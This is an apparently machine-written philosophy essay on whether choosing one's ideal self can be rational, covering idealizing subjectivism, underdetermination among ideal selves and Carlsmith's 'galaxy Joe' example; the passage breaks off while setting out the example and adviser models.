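# Whether deliberation about who to become can be rational: self-constitution and choosing one's ideal standard

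## What it means to choose one’s ideal standard

A person deliberates about who to become when she asks what to care about, and by what measure to judge her own life, before she asks how to get what she wants. Philosophers have studied this under names such as self-constitution, self-creation and self-legislation, and they disagree about whether it can be rational. Ordinary practical reasoning takes some aims for granted and looks for the best way to serve them. When the aims themselves are in doubt, it is hard to see where the reasoning could start. A *standard* is whatever we use to judge whether a person's choices and values are mistaken, and the difficulty concerns someone who has to settle on a standard for herself.

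The philosopher Alex Horne gives the example of an imaginary woman, Greenie. She wants health, happiness, interesting work and good relationships, and above all she wants to protect the environment. Several lives would give her these things in different proportions. She could be a conservationist, a climate scientist in New York or a green-technology investor in Brussels. She could also become an eco-terrorist who blows up coal-fired power stations, and Horne supposes that she might do well at it, with loyal comrades, absorbing plans and a strong sense of purpose. Greenie is not currently considering sabotage, but that alone does not rule it out, because there may be many good lives she has never considered.

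Suppose Greenie tries to decide by asking what a wiser version of herself would want, one who knew all the facts and whose desires no longer conflicted. There is more than one such version, because her values could be made coherent in more than one way. She could become a well-informed, coherent conservationist or an equally well-informed, coherent saboteur. Each would have firm views about what she should do, so she has to decide which of them to listen to.

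### Why philosophers idealize

On the simplest account of reasons, a person has a reason to do whatever would serve one of her desires, regardless of what a wiser version of herself would want. Bernard Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, showed that this is too simple. He imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the liquid in front of him is gin, when it is petrol. Williams is torn over whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. It would be very odd to say that he does, and natural to say that he only thinks he does. Yet if he drinks it, his desire and belief explain the act in the way that reasons explain any act, and the explanation has the same form as it would if the belief were true.

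Williams holds that the man has no reason to drink. Reasons bear on a person's rationality as well as on the explanation of what he does, so a theory of reasons should cover what he could correctly conclude about himself by deliberating. Williams adds a condition that a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong in thinking that the act would satisfy it. Either part of this condition can rule out a reason to drink the petrol, depending on how we describe the man's desire. If he wants to drink what is in this bottle, his desire depends on a false belief about its contents. If he wants gin, he is wrong in thinking that drinking from the bottle would satisfy his desire. Under both descriptions, he acts rationally relative to what he believes.

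Deliberation can correct more than false beliefs. Williams counts imagination as part of it. Someone who pictures concretely what a hoped-for change would be like may lose the desire for it, or acquire a new one. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives similar cases about well-being. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Another person has no desire for pineapple but would love it on tasting it. In both cases, the person's actual desires are a poor guide to what would be good for them.

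Williams considers only what a person could reach by deliberating from the motives he already has. Other philosophers describe an improved version of the person and give authority to her preferences. Sobel traces this idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Under that test, roughly, the better of two options for a person is the one she prefers for its own sake when she is fully acquainted with both and sets morality aside.

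### Idealizing subjectivism

The *actual self* is the person who deliberates, with her limited information and conflicting values. Her *idealized self*, or ideal self, is the same person as she would be after some improvement. The *idealization procedure* is the real or imagined process that leads from the actual self to the idealized self. Some procedures supply full information, some add vivid imagination, and some remove conflicts among her values.

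*Idealizing subjectivism* is the view that something is valuable for a person if and only if, and because, she would value it after an idealization procedure. To "value" something can mean to desire it, approve of it, care about it or judge it valuable on reflection, depending on the version of the view. "Valuable for a person" means that the thing gives her, but not necessarily anyone else, reasons to act.

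The words "and because" make the view subjectivist. Suppose that old forests have value whatever anyone thinks of them, and that everybody with full information would recognise it. A forest would then be valuable for Greenie exactly when her fully informed self valued it, so the "if and only if" would hold, but the forest's value would explain her attitude. A subjectivist thinks that the attitude explains the value. In Sobel's terms, the right sort of desire grounds what is good for a person rather than merely tracking it. Subjectivism could be true even if all idealized people valued the same things, provided that their valuing explained the value.

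Sobel considers an objection to this commitment from David Enoch. We have good reason to repair a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, we would have no such reason. Similarly, if a person's attitudes are what make things valuable, there would seem to be no reason to improve her before consulting her. Sobel replies that the improvement gives her an accurate idea of her options. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream she likes best should first get rid of the taste of toothpaste, even though only her own liking makes a flavour her favourite.

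Sobel's reply works well when someone doesn't know what an option is like. It helps less when someone's values conflict, since Greenie might know exactly what each possible life would be like and still be torn between them. Enoch was not persuaded, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he returned to the complaint that such theories privilege some of our responses over others.

According to idealizing subjectivism, there are no facts about what is valuable for Greenie until some ideal self's attitudes fix them. Her ideal selves disagree, and she can't choose among them by asking which one sees the value of forests and friendships most accurately. She could ask that if forests and friendships had value independently of her.

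### What to do, what to value, whom to follow

Greenie faces three questions that are easily confused: what to do, what to value, and which idealized self to defer to. She could settle what to do and leave the other two open, for instance by taking the New York job for two years because the salary is good. She could also be sure of her values and still not know what to do, since, as Williams points out, a person can have a reason to do something and stronger reasons not to. The third question arises only when she has agreed to be guided by an idealized version of herself and then finds that there are several.

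To *defer* to someone is to treat her verdict as settling, or strongly guiding, what one does or values. Patients defer to doctors, who know things they do not. Williams allows that a person may act on the word of a trusted authority, believing there is some reason for the act without knowing what it is, but he regards such cases as secondary to those in which the person sees the reason for himself. Deference to an ideal self is stranger. A doctor's saying that a drug is safe does not make it safe, but if idealizing subjectivism is true, an ideal self's valuing something makes it valuable for the actual self.

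Someone who knows all the facts may still have a decision to make. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that even knowing what we ought to do, if this is just knowing one more fact, does not settle what to do. He is arguing against realism, the view that there are mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, but the point seems to apply to subjectivism too. If Greenie learned that the conservationist fitted the definition of an ideal self slightly better than the saboteur did, she could accept this as a fact and still wonder whether to follow the conservationist.

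How Greenie answers also bears on whether she runs her own life. A person has *self-governance* when she is guided by attitudes that reflect where she stands, not just by whatever happens to move her. If Greenie goes out to cut a pipeline after a night of bad news, and disowns the impulse by morning, she was moved by something in her but did not govern herself. *Autonomy* in the Kantian sense is more demanding, because an autonomous person is subject only to laws she gives herself. Someone can govern herself while accepting that she did not make all the standards that bind her, but she cannot then count as autonomous in Kant's sense, which is why the problem of choosing a standard is so pressing for Kantians.

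### The argument that the choice cannot be rational

The general problem behind Greenie's case is an argument with five premises, reconstructed here from parts that philosophers have used against different opponents and in different terms.

1. A decision is rational only if it answers to a standard.
2. The standard for choosing an ideal is one that the agent already accepts, or one that the ideal itself supplies, or there is none.
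3. If she already accepts it, it settles the matter and she chooses nothing fundamental.
4. If the ideal supplies it, the choice is circular.
5. If there is none, the choice is arbitrary.

If all five are true, nobody ever makes a choice of ideal that is both fundamental and rational.

Premise 1 seems modest because a decision can be rational only if it could have been a mistake, and it can be a mistake only by some standard.

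To see the force of premise 3, suppose Greenie already puts non-violence above everything else. The saboteur is then ruled out before she begins to deliberate, and she is only applying a standard she already had. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) develops a related dilemma from a paradox of Galen Strawson's. If a person's new values follow rationally from her old ones, her old self already contained the new one and she has created nothing. If the new values have no rational connection to the old ones, she has changed, but the change is not her own doing.

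For premise 4, suppose that Greenie asks both the saboteur and the conservationist whom to follow. Each is sincere and fully informed, and each recommends herself. Their answers don't help Greenie, because she wanted to know whose recommendations to trust.

In the remaining case, Greenie has no standard for choosing and might as well toss a coin. The arbitrariness matters because the outcome fixes what she will afterwards count as a success or a mistake. Alasdair MacIntyre raised a similar worry about Kierkegaard's *Either/Or*, in which the reader faces a choice between an aesthetic and an ethical way of life. According to *Macintyre's Critique of Kierkegaard Revisited*, MacIntyre argues that the ethical has authority only if reasons support it, but the ultimate reason Kierkegaard offers is the act of choice itself. A person can presumably abandon a standard she adopted for no reason just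 as arbitrarily, and it is hard to see how it could bind her in the meantime.

O'Shea's *A Law of One's Own* comes nearest to giving the whole argument. It discusses radical constructivists, who hold that all authority in practical reasoning comes from laws that agents give themselves. If reasons already determine which law an agent should adopt, her adopting it adds nothing. If no reasons do, she chooses it on a whim. Self-legislation is therefore "either redundant or arbitrary". Some philosophers accept the arbitrariness. O'Shea cites Sharon Street, who holds that a person's judgments constrain what else she can consistently judge, that nothing else constrains her, and that values are therefore relative to the person. On such a view, Greenie could become a saboteur without error if her judgments were coherent.

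The second premise is less secure than it looks. It leaves out the possibility that a standard binds Greenie whether or not she accepts it and whichever ideal she prefers. The other premises have their critics too, and the main answers to the argument differ in which one they give up:

- Defenders of *radical choice*, a choice of fundamental values that no prior reason settles, can reject premise 1 and say that a person may choose lucidly and responsibly with no standard to answer to.
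- Christine Korsgaard rejects premise 2, because she thinks that anyone who acts at all is already subject to certain standards.
- A vote among the ideal selves would also get round premise 2, since the standard would come from all of them jointly and not from the one that wins.
- Decision theorists who study changing values can reject premise 2 as well, by building a standard out of the values a person has now together with those she may come to have.
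- Horne rejects premise 3 and lets the actual self choose the ideal that appeals to her, without supposing that her present values had made the choice already.
- Harry Frankfurt and Michael Bratman give grounds for rejecting premise 3 too, since on their accounts attitudes that a person already has can speak for her and still leave her something to decide.
- Those who rely on *self-endorsing procedures*, which the selves they produce would approve of, reject premise 4 and treat that approval as a point in the procedure’s favour.
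- Callard rejects premise 4 on other grounds, arguing that a person can be guided by a self she does not yet fully understand and come to understand her better on the way.
- Ruth Chang rejects premise 5, because she thinks that where other reasons run out a person can, by an act of will, make something a reason for herself.

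## Why one person can have several ideal selves

Some agents would have only one ideal self. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written the goal of maximizing paperclips into a specific part of its design. Anyone who wants to know what Clippy values can look there. The programmers can also give Clippy more knowledge and intelligence and check that the goal stays the same. The improved robot will be better at producing paperclips, but nobody needs to consult it to learn what Clippy values.

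People have no such place to look. Their desires, habits, intuitions and beliefs run together and often conflict. An idealizing subjectivist applies an idealization procedure to all of these and counts the result as the person's values. He can't require the procedure to leave her values unchanged, as Clippy's engineers could, because on his view her values are whatever the procedure produces. Nor can he look for the procedure that best tracks what is valuable for her, since there is nothing to track until a procedure has been chosen. Yet some procedures are clearly bad. A blow on the head might leave someone wanting only to eat bricks, and we wouldn't call the result her ideal self.

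One of Carlsmith's smaller examples shows how several good procedures could disagree. Francene would rather go on holiday to New York than San Francisco, to San Francisco than Los Angeles, and to Los Angeles than New York. She pays to swap one ticket for the next, and goes round in a circle losing money. Carlsmith supposes that on reflection she would rank New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles third. But she could become consistent by giving up any one of her three preferences:

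- If she gives up Los Angeles over New York, she gets the ranking Carlsmith describes.
- If she gives up New York over San Francisco, she ranks San Francisco first, then Los Angeles, then New York.
- If she gives up San Francisco over Los Angeles, she ranks Los Angeles first, then New York, then San Francisco.

All three rankings are coherent, and each keeps two of Francene's original preferences. Coherence therefore doesn't favour any of them, though some further fact about her might, such as that she holds one preference only weakly. Philosophers call it *underdetermination* when the facts about an agent equally support more than one ideal self or option.

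Joshua Gert expects subjectivism to leave people with fewer rational options than objectivism does, because it is more plausible to measure desires on a single scale of strength than to measure objective values that way. Horne replies that idealization takes away this advantage. It rules out options that only an ignorant person would want, but it adds every option she would want if she knew about it, including fruits she has never tasted and careers she has never heard of. An objectivist can also rule out Greenie's career in sabotage by holding that there are reasons not to kill people whatever anyone wants, while a subjectivist has to count it as a rational option if a coherent and well-informed Greenie would choose it.

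### Comparing whole lives

Greenie would have only one adviser if a single ideal self could survey and compare all her possible lives. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this standpoint a "birds-eye point of view" and argues that nobody could occupy it. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, illustrates the reasoning with ice cream. Someone who chooses liquorice over peach ends up with the same tastes as if she had chosen peach. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also deciding which of her sensibilities to cultivate and which to stifle.

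A person can fully appreciate either of these lives only if she is already a certain sort of person. She needs empathy even to grasp how much she hurts her friends by pointing out their faults, and she may not have it. The fully informed self, which Rosati calls an "Ideal Advisor", would need to appreciate both lives from the inside. Rosati argues that this advisor would have to be so chameleon-like that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference between them. If she kept a settled character, she would see at least one of the lives only from outside.

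Strictly, this is an argument that the Ideal Advisor doesn't exist. Horne uses a dilemma to get from there to several ideal selves. If one ideal self could take in all of Greenie's possible lives and found several equally attractive, she would have a single adviser who couldn't tell her which to choose. If no self could take them all in, she would have several advisers, each at home in one life and perhaps horrified by another. Either way, her choice is still underdetermined.

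Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown the Advisor to be impossible rather than just very hard to imagine. He also points out that her arguments work only against theories on which full information means everything there is to know. They would not apply to a theory that required only everything the person is capable of knowing. That seems right, but it doesn't give Greenie a single ideal self. What she is capable of knowing depends partly on who she has become, so the conservationist and the saboteur could each know everything she can and still disagree.

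Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking how anyone could acquire the information. *Against utilitarianism*, by the pseudonymous writer gwern, lays out the structure of Sobel's argument. If an informed agent doesn't live through the possible lives, she misses whatever can be learned only by experience. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she will experience the later ones differently from how the original person would have. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already experienced many kisses can't find out what a kiss would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone.

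The agent might instead forget each life before starting the next. She would then experience each life afresh, but she would be judging at different times and on incomplete information, so her judgments could contradict one another. We would need a way to weigh them. This version replaces the single informed self with a series of judges, which is the situation the informed self was meant to prevent.

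Gwern thinks Sobel asks too much of the informed agent by requiring that she never err. Any agent with any moral outlook could face questions she can't settle, so an argument that relies on this requirement would count against every moral theory. This is a fair reply if we want an adviser who is usually better than we are, but it is a weaker defense of idealizing subjectivism. If an ideal self's attitudes are what make one life better for Greenie than another, that self can't get the comparison roughly right, because there is no correct answer for her to approximate unless an even better-informed self supplies it.

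Sobel later became more hopeful. In a review of *From Valuing to Value*, the 2016 collection of Sobel's essays, Bramble reports Sobel's suggestion that an agent might compare possible futures two at a time, without holding them all in one mind. Or we might not need comparisons at all, because we could measure how good a life is for the person living it by how far it satisfies her preferences, with a figure such as 74 per cent. Bramble is pessimistic about building a detailed ranking out of pairs, and doubts that a person's preferences about her own life are well informed if she knows little about the alternatives. Comparisons in pairs can also go round in a circle, as Francene's do. And if the saboteur and the conservationist both scored 74 per cent by their own preferences, Greenie would still not know whose preferences to adopt.

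### Order, novels and bliss

Even if one person could hold all the information in her mind, what she ended up valuing might still depend on the order in which she learned it. Carlsmith points out that values often form by accident. In his example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, and you follow her to Delaware for her medical residency, start reading Seneca and make libertarian friends. An ideal self has time to read everything, but if she reads Seneca early, that will affect how she reads the rest. Order is bound to matter for some experiences, such as a first kiss, which she can have only once. Imagining a fully informed self who springs into existence with no history wouldn't help much because, as Carlsmith notes, there might be many equally qualified selves like this, with very different values.

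Two of Carlsmith's cases concern a single experience that changes what a person values. In one, a novel with no falsehoods or direct errors of logic regularly turns its readers into egoists. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist is dismayed to learn that it would do the same to her. Before reading it, she may well think of it as brainwashing, but afterward she would think it had opened her eyes to a better way of living. In the other, people who use a bliss machine come to see time in it as the highest good. The machine gives their brains very strong reward signals, of the same kind as those from travel, good food or love. Someone who now cares more about other things than about pleasure learns that she too would come to think this way.

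Carlsmith thinks it is too simple to call persuasion illegitimate whenever it would have worked whatever its content, as with an orator who could convince his audience of anything. We become attached to our home towns and families in much the same way, since we would have loved others had we grown up among them. The test also doesn't rule out the novel, which works because of what is in it.

A self could know every sentence of the novel, and know exactly what it does to readers, without having been changed by it. The two sides disagree about whether she would be missing a piece of information or only an effect. If she would be missing information, the requirement of full information favours the self who has read the novel. An objectivist could also ask whether readers of the novel come closer to the truth about egoism. A subjectivist can't appeal to such a truth, and so is left with two candidates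 for the woman's ideal self.

### Looking for a tie-breaker

Information looks like the most promising way to single out one of the ideal selves without relying on what the actual self thinks of them. Loeb (1995) observes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that it seems obvious that our motivations change for the better when we learn more. For example, someone who wants to see a man hanged loses the desire on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In a case like this, the person keeps the same aim and corrects a mistake about how to achieve it. Carlsmith suspects that idealizing subjectivism gets much of its appeal from such cases, although it mainly deals with people whose aims conflict.

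Carlsmith takes more seriously the thought that a fully informed person already has everything she can get from the world. If there are no independent values to discover, she has no reason to put off deciding in case she learns something new. But according to subjectivists who follow Hume, facts alone don't settle what to want for its own sake. If Greenie's partial knowledge of conservation and sabotage doesn't settle which to care about, complete knowledge won't either, so requiring full information can rule out only ignorant selves.

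Coherence did not settle Francene's holiday, and it does not settle ethical questions either. Carlsmith describes a man, Giovanni, who thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit when the money could have saved a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up at least one of these beliefs. Many philosophers would tell him to seek reflective equilibrium, a stable state in which his principles and his judgments about cases fit together. But he will reach different equilibria depending on how he weighs simple principles against intuitions.

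Nick Beckstead suggested to Carlsmith that we should use whatever weighting works in fields with right answers. If simple theories in physics tend to be true, simplicity would count in favour of an ethical view too. Carlsmith sees no reason why it should. Simplicity would count in physics because it helps us find the truth, but for a subjectivist there is not yet any truth about Giovanni's values to find.

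Horne considers a subjectivist who says that elegance, simplicity and the other theoretical virtues are part of what it means to idealize someone. This answers the complaint that they are objective values brought in from outside. But Horne argues that if a self must have these virtues to count as ideal, then all of Greenie's ideal selves have them, so the virtues can't break a tie. The subjectivist could require the greatest possible elegance and hope that only one self achieves it. Horne replies that the subjectivist would need an argument that this usually happens, and that the complexity of idealization doesn't provide one. The virtues could also conflict, since the most elegant self might not be the most creative.

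Closeness to the actual self is the most natural tie-breaker. When two scientific theories fit the evidence equally well, some philosophers prefer the one that requires fewer changes to what we already believe. Greenie might likewise follow the ideal self who keeps most of her present values, whom she would also find easier to understand. Horne objects that we could measure closeness by the number of values kept, their strength, how long she has held them or how much else depends on them, and he expects ties for many people even once we have chosen a measure. Francene's three rankings, for example, tie if we count preferences. Beaulieu (1997), replying to Rosati in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, treats a person's ideals as part of her motivational system. If he is right, an ideal self who kept Greenie's ideals and dropped most of her everyday desires might be closer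 to her than one who did the reverse.

Horne doubts one possible defence of closeness, that an ideal self who keeps more of Greenie's values will be a richer person, while the others may be single-minded and thin. He cites Michael Smith's view that deliberation creates desires as well as destroying them, because people look for a systematic justification of what they want. A self who starts from a few of Greenie's values could therefore end up with as many values as any other. If richness is what matters, the subjectivist also needs to explain why a complicated life should count for more than devotion to one cause.

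Horne's deepest objection is that we idealize people because their present values are unreliable, so it is strange to choose the ideal self who departs from them least. He also says that none of Greenie's ideal selves is more truly her than another, since each is Greenie with full information and no errors of reasoning. A defender of closeness can answer part of this. He could set aside the desires that depend on false beliefs, then choose the ideal self who keeps most of the rest. An ideal self would then not count as closer to Greenie for sharing her mistakes. But this would not explain why the remaining values should outrank those she would acquire by further reflection, and it would not solve the problem of measuring closeness.

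### Enoch's challenge

Since none of these features picks out a single self, why idealize at all? Enoch asks this in *Why Idealize?* (2005), the article to which Sobel replied. His comparison with a watch is part of a dilemma. Subjectivists want a person's good to connect with the person herself, so they have an obvious reason to give authority to her actual desires. But actual desires give the wrong results. Idealized desires give better results, but Enoch thinks the only good reason to consult them is that they track values that were already there.

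Enoch considers other reasons a subjectivist might offer. The better results are not enough by themselves, because in principle we could construct many theories that yield them. Subjectivists can also point out that when we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that we do this because we tacitly believe in independent values, and imagination seems a good way of finding out about them. He concedes that subjectivists are in a stronger position if they admit to revising our ordinary thinking about value rather than describing it.

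Sobel's reply, that idealizing gives a person an accurate idea of her options, rests on a claim about what it is to want something. If a woman would stop wanting to marry her sweetheart once she knew what the marriage would be like, then in one sense she doesn't really want that marriage, only the one she imagines. Informed desires are more truly desires for their objects, and Sobel thinks a subjectivist can therefore prefer them without assuming anything about which objects are good. He also denies that only actual desires connect a person with her good. Visitors ask local people where to eat, and it would be very odd for them to refuse the advice because it might give them alien desires.

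Arthur Ripstein argued that we can choose among ways of idealizing a person only by looking at their results, which means relying on an independent standard. Sobel answers that we can choose by aiming for accuracy. That seems right when one way of idealizing is more accurate than another, but aiming for accuracy doesn't help us choose between two of Greenie's ideal selves who understand every option equally well.

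Sobel's reply to Enoch also depends on what Sobel, following Henry Sidgwick, calls a "perfect forecast" of each option. He accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide such a forecast. His 1994 article gave reasons to doubt that anyone could have one for every life she might lead, and he mentions those doubts in the reply but doesn't try to answer them.

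Enoch stood by his complaint in his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have missed that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. He thinks subjectivism does require idealizing people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. If he is right about the different roles, a good argument for idealization in one role may not support it in another.

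### Will the ideal selves agree?

Perhaps the procedures would all lead to the same values. Then Greenie wouldn't have to choose one, since the order in which she read the books and the way she resolved her conflicts wouldn't affect her final values. Carlsmith allows for this possibility. His examples don't rule it out, because he stipulates that the novel and the machine change people's values. They leave open how often anything like this would happen to people who reflect carefully.

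We have less reason to expect agreement here than in science, though. Physicists who use different methods tend to agree eventually, partly because there is something for them to be right about. A subjectivist needs another explanation, perhaps that human psychology limits what conclusions we can reach by reflecting. He must also say which procedures must give the same result. A blow to the head presumably doesn't count, but to exclude the bliss machine he would need some of the distinctions that proved hard to draw.

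A more modest response is to tolerate some disagreement among a person's plausible ideal selves. Carlsmith suggests that they may still agree on a good deal, just as some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. None of these selves is likely to want to spend her life eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake whichever self she followed. She might also be right to think that any of them would make a better world than she could in her present ignorance.

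This is a good reply to anyone who says that idealization is useless unless it gives a unique answer. It works less well when the ideal selves disagree about something serious. Greenie has to decide whether to blow up a power station, whereas a man who is borderline bald doesn't have to do anything about it. Gert thinks that leaving people plenty of latitude is a merit in a theory of rationality. Horne accepts tossing a coin to choose between two breakfast cereals, but thinks it frivolous to choose a life that way.

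Some people might say it is rational to bet on convergence anyway. If the procedures agree, Greenie loses something by keeping her present convictions. If they don't, no outcome is better than another, and she loses nothing by deferring. Lukas Gloor, who writes about moral anti-realism, disputed this argument in a reply to Carlsmith. He thinks it works for people whose values are still largely unformed. But someone with firm convictions, who isn't making any easily identified mistake, could give up a cause she thinks worth fighting for in exchange for the more or less arbitrary result of one procedure among many.

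The disagreement can be stated in terms of expected value. Let *p* be Greenie's credence that the procedures converge, *G* what she would gain by deferring if they do, and *L* what she would lose by deferring if they don't, all measured by what she cares about now. Deferring is the better bet when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. The argument for betting on convergence assumes that *L* is zero, so any chance of a gain is enough. Gloor argues that for many people *L* is not zero. If *p* were 0.3, *G* were 10 and *L* were 5, deferring would have an expected gain of 3 and an expected loss of 3.5.

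Gloor also holds that moral reflection matters to a person in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to change her mind. Awkwardly, this implies that fanatics, who are certain of their convictions, have the least to gain from reflecting on them. For people with some firm convictions and some open questions, he recommends conservative procedures, which fill in what is unsettled and protect the rest. Carlsmith replied that conservatism might be reasonable even for people who are very unsure of their values. If Greenie were firmly against violence, she could accept only procedures that left her opposition to it alone. That would rule out the saboteur, but only by exempting her opposition to violence from reflection that might have tested it.

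## Whether an idealized self is still you, and why you should defer to it

Even if Greenie's ideal selves all agreed, or she could narrow them down to one, she would still need a reason to listen. A well-informed and coherent stranger has no authority over her life, so for an ideal self to have that authority, it must stand in some relation to her that the stranger does not.

The ideal self might be numerically identical to Greenie, meaning that she is the same person and not just a very similar one. Or she might be psychologically continuous with Greenie, through overlapping chains of memory, belief, intention and character. Or her values might derive from Greenie's by steps that Greenie accepts.

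### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith suspects that anyone with full information would be more like a god than like the modestly improved ordinary person subjectivists often describe. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a computationally optimal brain the size of a galaxy. In galaxy Joe's favourite world, intricate patterns of light bounce off tiny mirror-like machines, computing something the present Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, mentions abstract jazz, and admits he can't explain the appeal. Asked whether it is conscious, he says the closest short answer is no.

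Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, and he can see what is good about that. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Joe would agree if he went through the procedure that produced galaxy Joe. He has to decide whether this gives him a reason to choose the mirrors now.

Even if galaxy Joe is Joe, that isn't enough to give galaxy Joe's values authority over Joe. Someone who has been brainwashed is still the same person, but we don't think her new values had authority over her before the brainwashing. Identity may not be necessary for authority either. Carlsmith points out that galaxy Joe's attitudes could determine what is valuable for Joe even if the two were different people, provided that some other relation, such as psychological continuity, held between them.

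Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for caring about continuity instead of identity. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a man's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, since they are two people, and there is no reason to think he is one rather than the other. Parfit concluded that the man is neither of them, but that his relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival.

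Greenie's ideal selves look rather like the two patients, because the conservationist and the saboteur both develop out of her. A defender of identity could agree with Horne that each of them is Greenie. But if she is identical with all of them, including those she finds repellent, identity gives her no reason to prefer one to another.

Parfit, however, was asking what we should care about in survival, which is a different question from whether a future self has authority over us. A man can dread the pain he will feel at eighty without thinking that his opinions at eighty should govern him now. Continuity is also easy to achieve. Parfit distinguished it from connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering an experience or still holding a belief. Continuity requires only a chain of such links, so the two ends of a long chain can have almost nothing in common. Suppose Joe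 grows into galaxy Joe by stages, each stage keeps nine-tenths of the values of the one before, and lost values never return. About 12 per cent of his original values would remain after twenty stages, and half of one per cent after fifty.

Carlsmith also imagines someone who is deciding whether to have his dog Fido put down and asks what Fido would want if he had a galaxy-sized brain and full information. Even if Fido got this brain gradually, so that he remained continuous with the original dog and perhaps identical with him, it seems strange to give the resulting mind much say over what Fido really values. The idea seems stranger still for an ant, and for a rock it hardly makes sense. Carlsmith offers this more as a source of unease than as a precise objection, but he asks what, if anything, makes humans different.

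### Steps a person can accept

One difference between Joe and Fido is that Joe can accept or reject a proposal to improve him. People want to be calmer, better informed or less selfish, and they can recognise a self with those traits as an improvement. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Ernesto is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his hand. He can't bear to do it, but if he could think dispassionately he would want himself to. Ernesto can understand that calmer self and see why he should listen to him. This capacity to understand and accept an improved self is the best argument for requiring an ideal self's values to derive from the actual self's by accepted steps.

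Unfortunately, a series of acceptable steps can lead a long way. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes a slippery slope that starts from the simple theory that a person is better off whenever she gets what she wants:

- A man wants a wrench only because he falsely believes that it will do a certain job, so we discount desires that rest on false beliefs.
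- Cathy would love to have a cat but wrongly thinks she is allergic, so we count what she would want without the false belief.
- Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, so we add whatever he would want with full information.
- Someone else has heard all about opera but would need to experience it to want it, so we add experience, and training too if the taste is an acquired one.
- Another person would find stand-up comedy immensely rewarding if he were less shy, so we start to change his character.

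Each correction seems reasonable given the one before, but we end up consulting an observer who has considered every option from the standpoint of every personality and ideology the person could acquire. Noggle finds it hard to see why the desires of such a godlike being should matter to her. The changes of character also have no obvious direction, because we can't test whether a personality is correct the way we can ask whether a belief is true. She might want a life of meditation if she became more spiritual, or an MBA if she became more worldly.

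How far Joe can change therefore depends on who has to accept the steps. If each self need only accept the next one, Joe can drift all the way to galaxy Joe, as he did by losing a tenth of his values at a time. If the present Joe has to accept every step himself, he can go only as far as he understands, and galaxy Joe is well beyond that. Joe could approve the whole process in advance, but he would then be accepting steps without knowing what they were.

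Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, places a similar limit on what an informed self may recommend. He argues that she can't reasonably want the actual self to have a desire that would be irrational for the actual self to have, or that the actual self couldn't rationally acquire. So what she could reliably convey limits what she can reasonably recommend. If Shemmer is right, galaxy Joe can't reasonably want Joe to want the mirrors, because he can't explain them to Joe. He might still want Joe to build them, just as a parent may want a child to swallow medicine without wanting the child to like it.

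### "So what?"

Joe could believe everything galaxy Joe tells him and remain unmoved. Rosati treats this as an objection to full-information theories, separate from her argument that no single adviser could compare all of a person's lives. She thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, or would care about in ordinary good conditions, when free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Norlin gives the example of a chocolate-hater, who doesn't have to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to. He leaves open whether ordinary people would care what their ideal advisers wanted, since that is an empirical question. But we couldn't learn from a survey whether they should care.

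The philosopher Mark Johnston, whom Noggle quotes, objected more bluntly that someone who learns that an ideal observer disagrees with her can say "So what?" without showing contempt for reason or value.

Sarch (2010) rejects the principle behind Rosati's objection. He argues that something can be intrinsically good for a person even if she can't care about it, and that none of Rosati's five arguments shows otherwise. If he is right, Joe's indifference doesn't prove that the mirrors would be bad or neutral for him. But this reply helps objectivists more than subjectivists. Subjectivists looked to a person's own desires so that her good wouldn't be alien to her, and a good she can't care about seems as alien as anything on an objectivist's list.

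Noggle tries to keep the connection by distinguishing the central concerns that make someone the person she is from more peripheral ones. If caring about conscious creatures is central to Joe, a self who has given it up for unconscious patterns of light has replaced Joe's values rather than corrected them. This gives a subjectivist a principled point at which to stop idealizing, before the ideal self becomes someone else in the sense that matters. It works less well for Greenie if her love of the environment and her horror of violence are both central and conflict with each other.

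### Examples and advisers

Even an idealized self who is close enough to trust may be a bad one to copy. *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (Tubert 2016) discusses a case that Michael Smith adapted from Gary Watson. A woman is so angry after a humiliating defeat at squash that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual woman walked over, she wouldn't be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent, so she ought to leave the court and calm down.

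The case shows that we can consult an ideal self in two ways. Call the actual person A, her fully rational version A+, and the circumstances C:

- On the *example model*, A has a reason to do something in C if A+ would want to do it herself in C.
- On the *adviser model*, A has a reason to do something in C if A+ would want A to do it in C.

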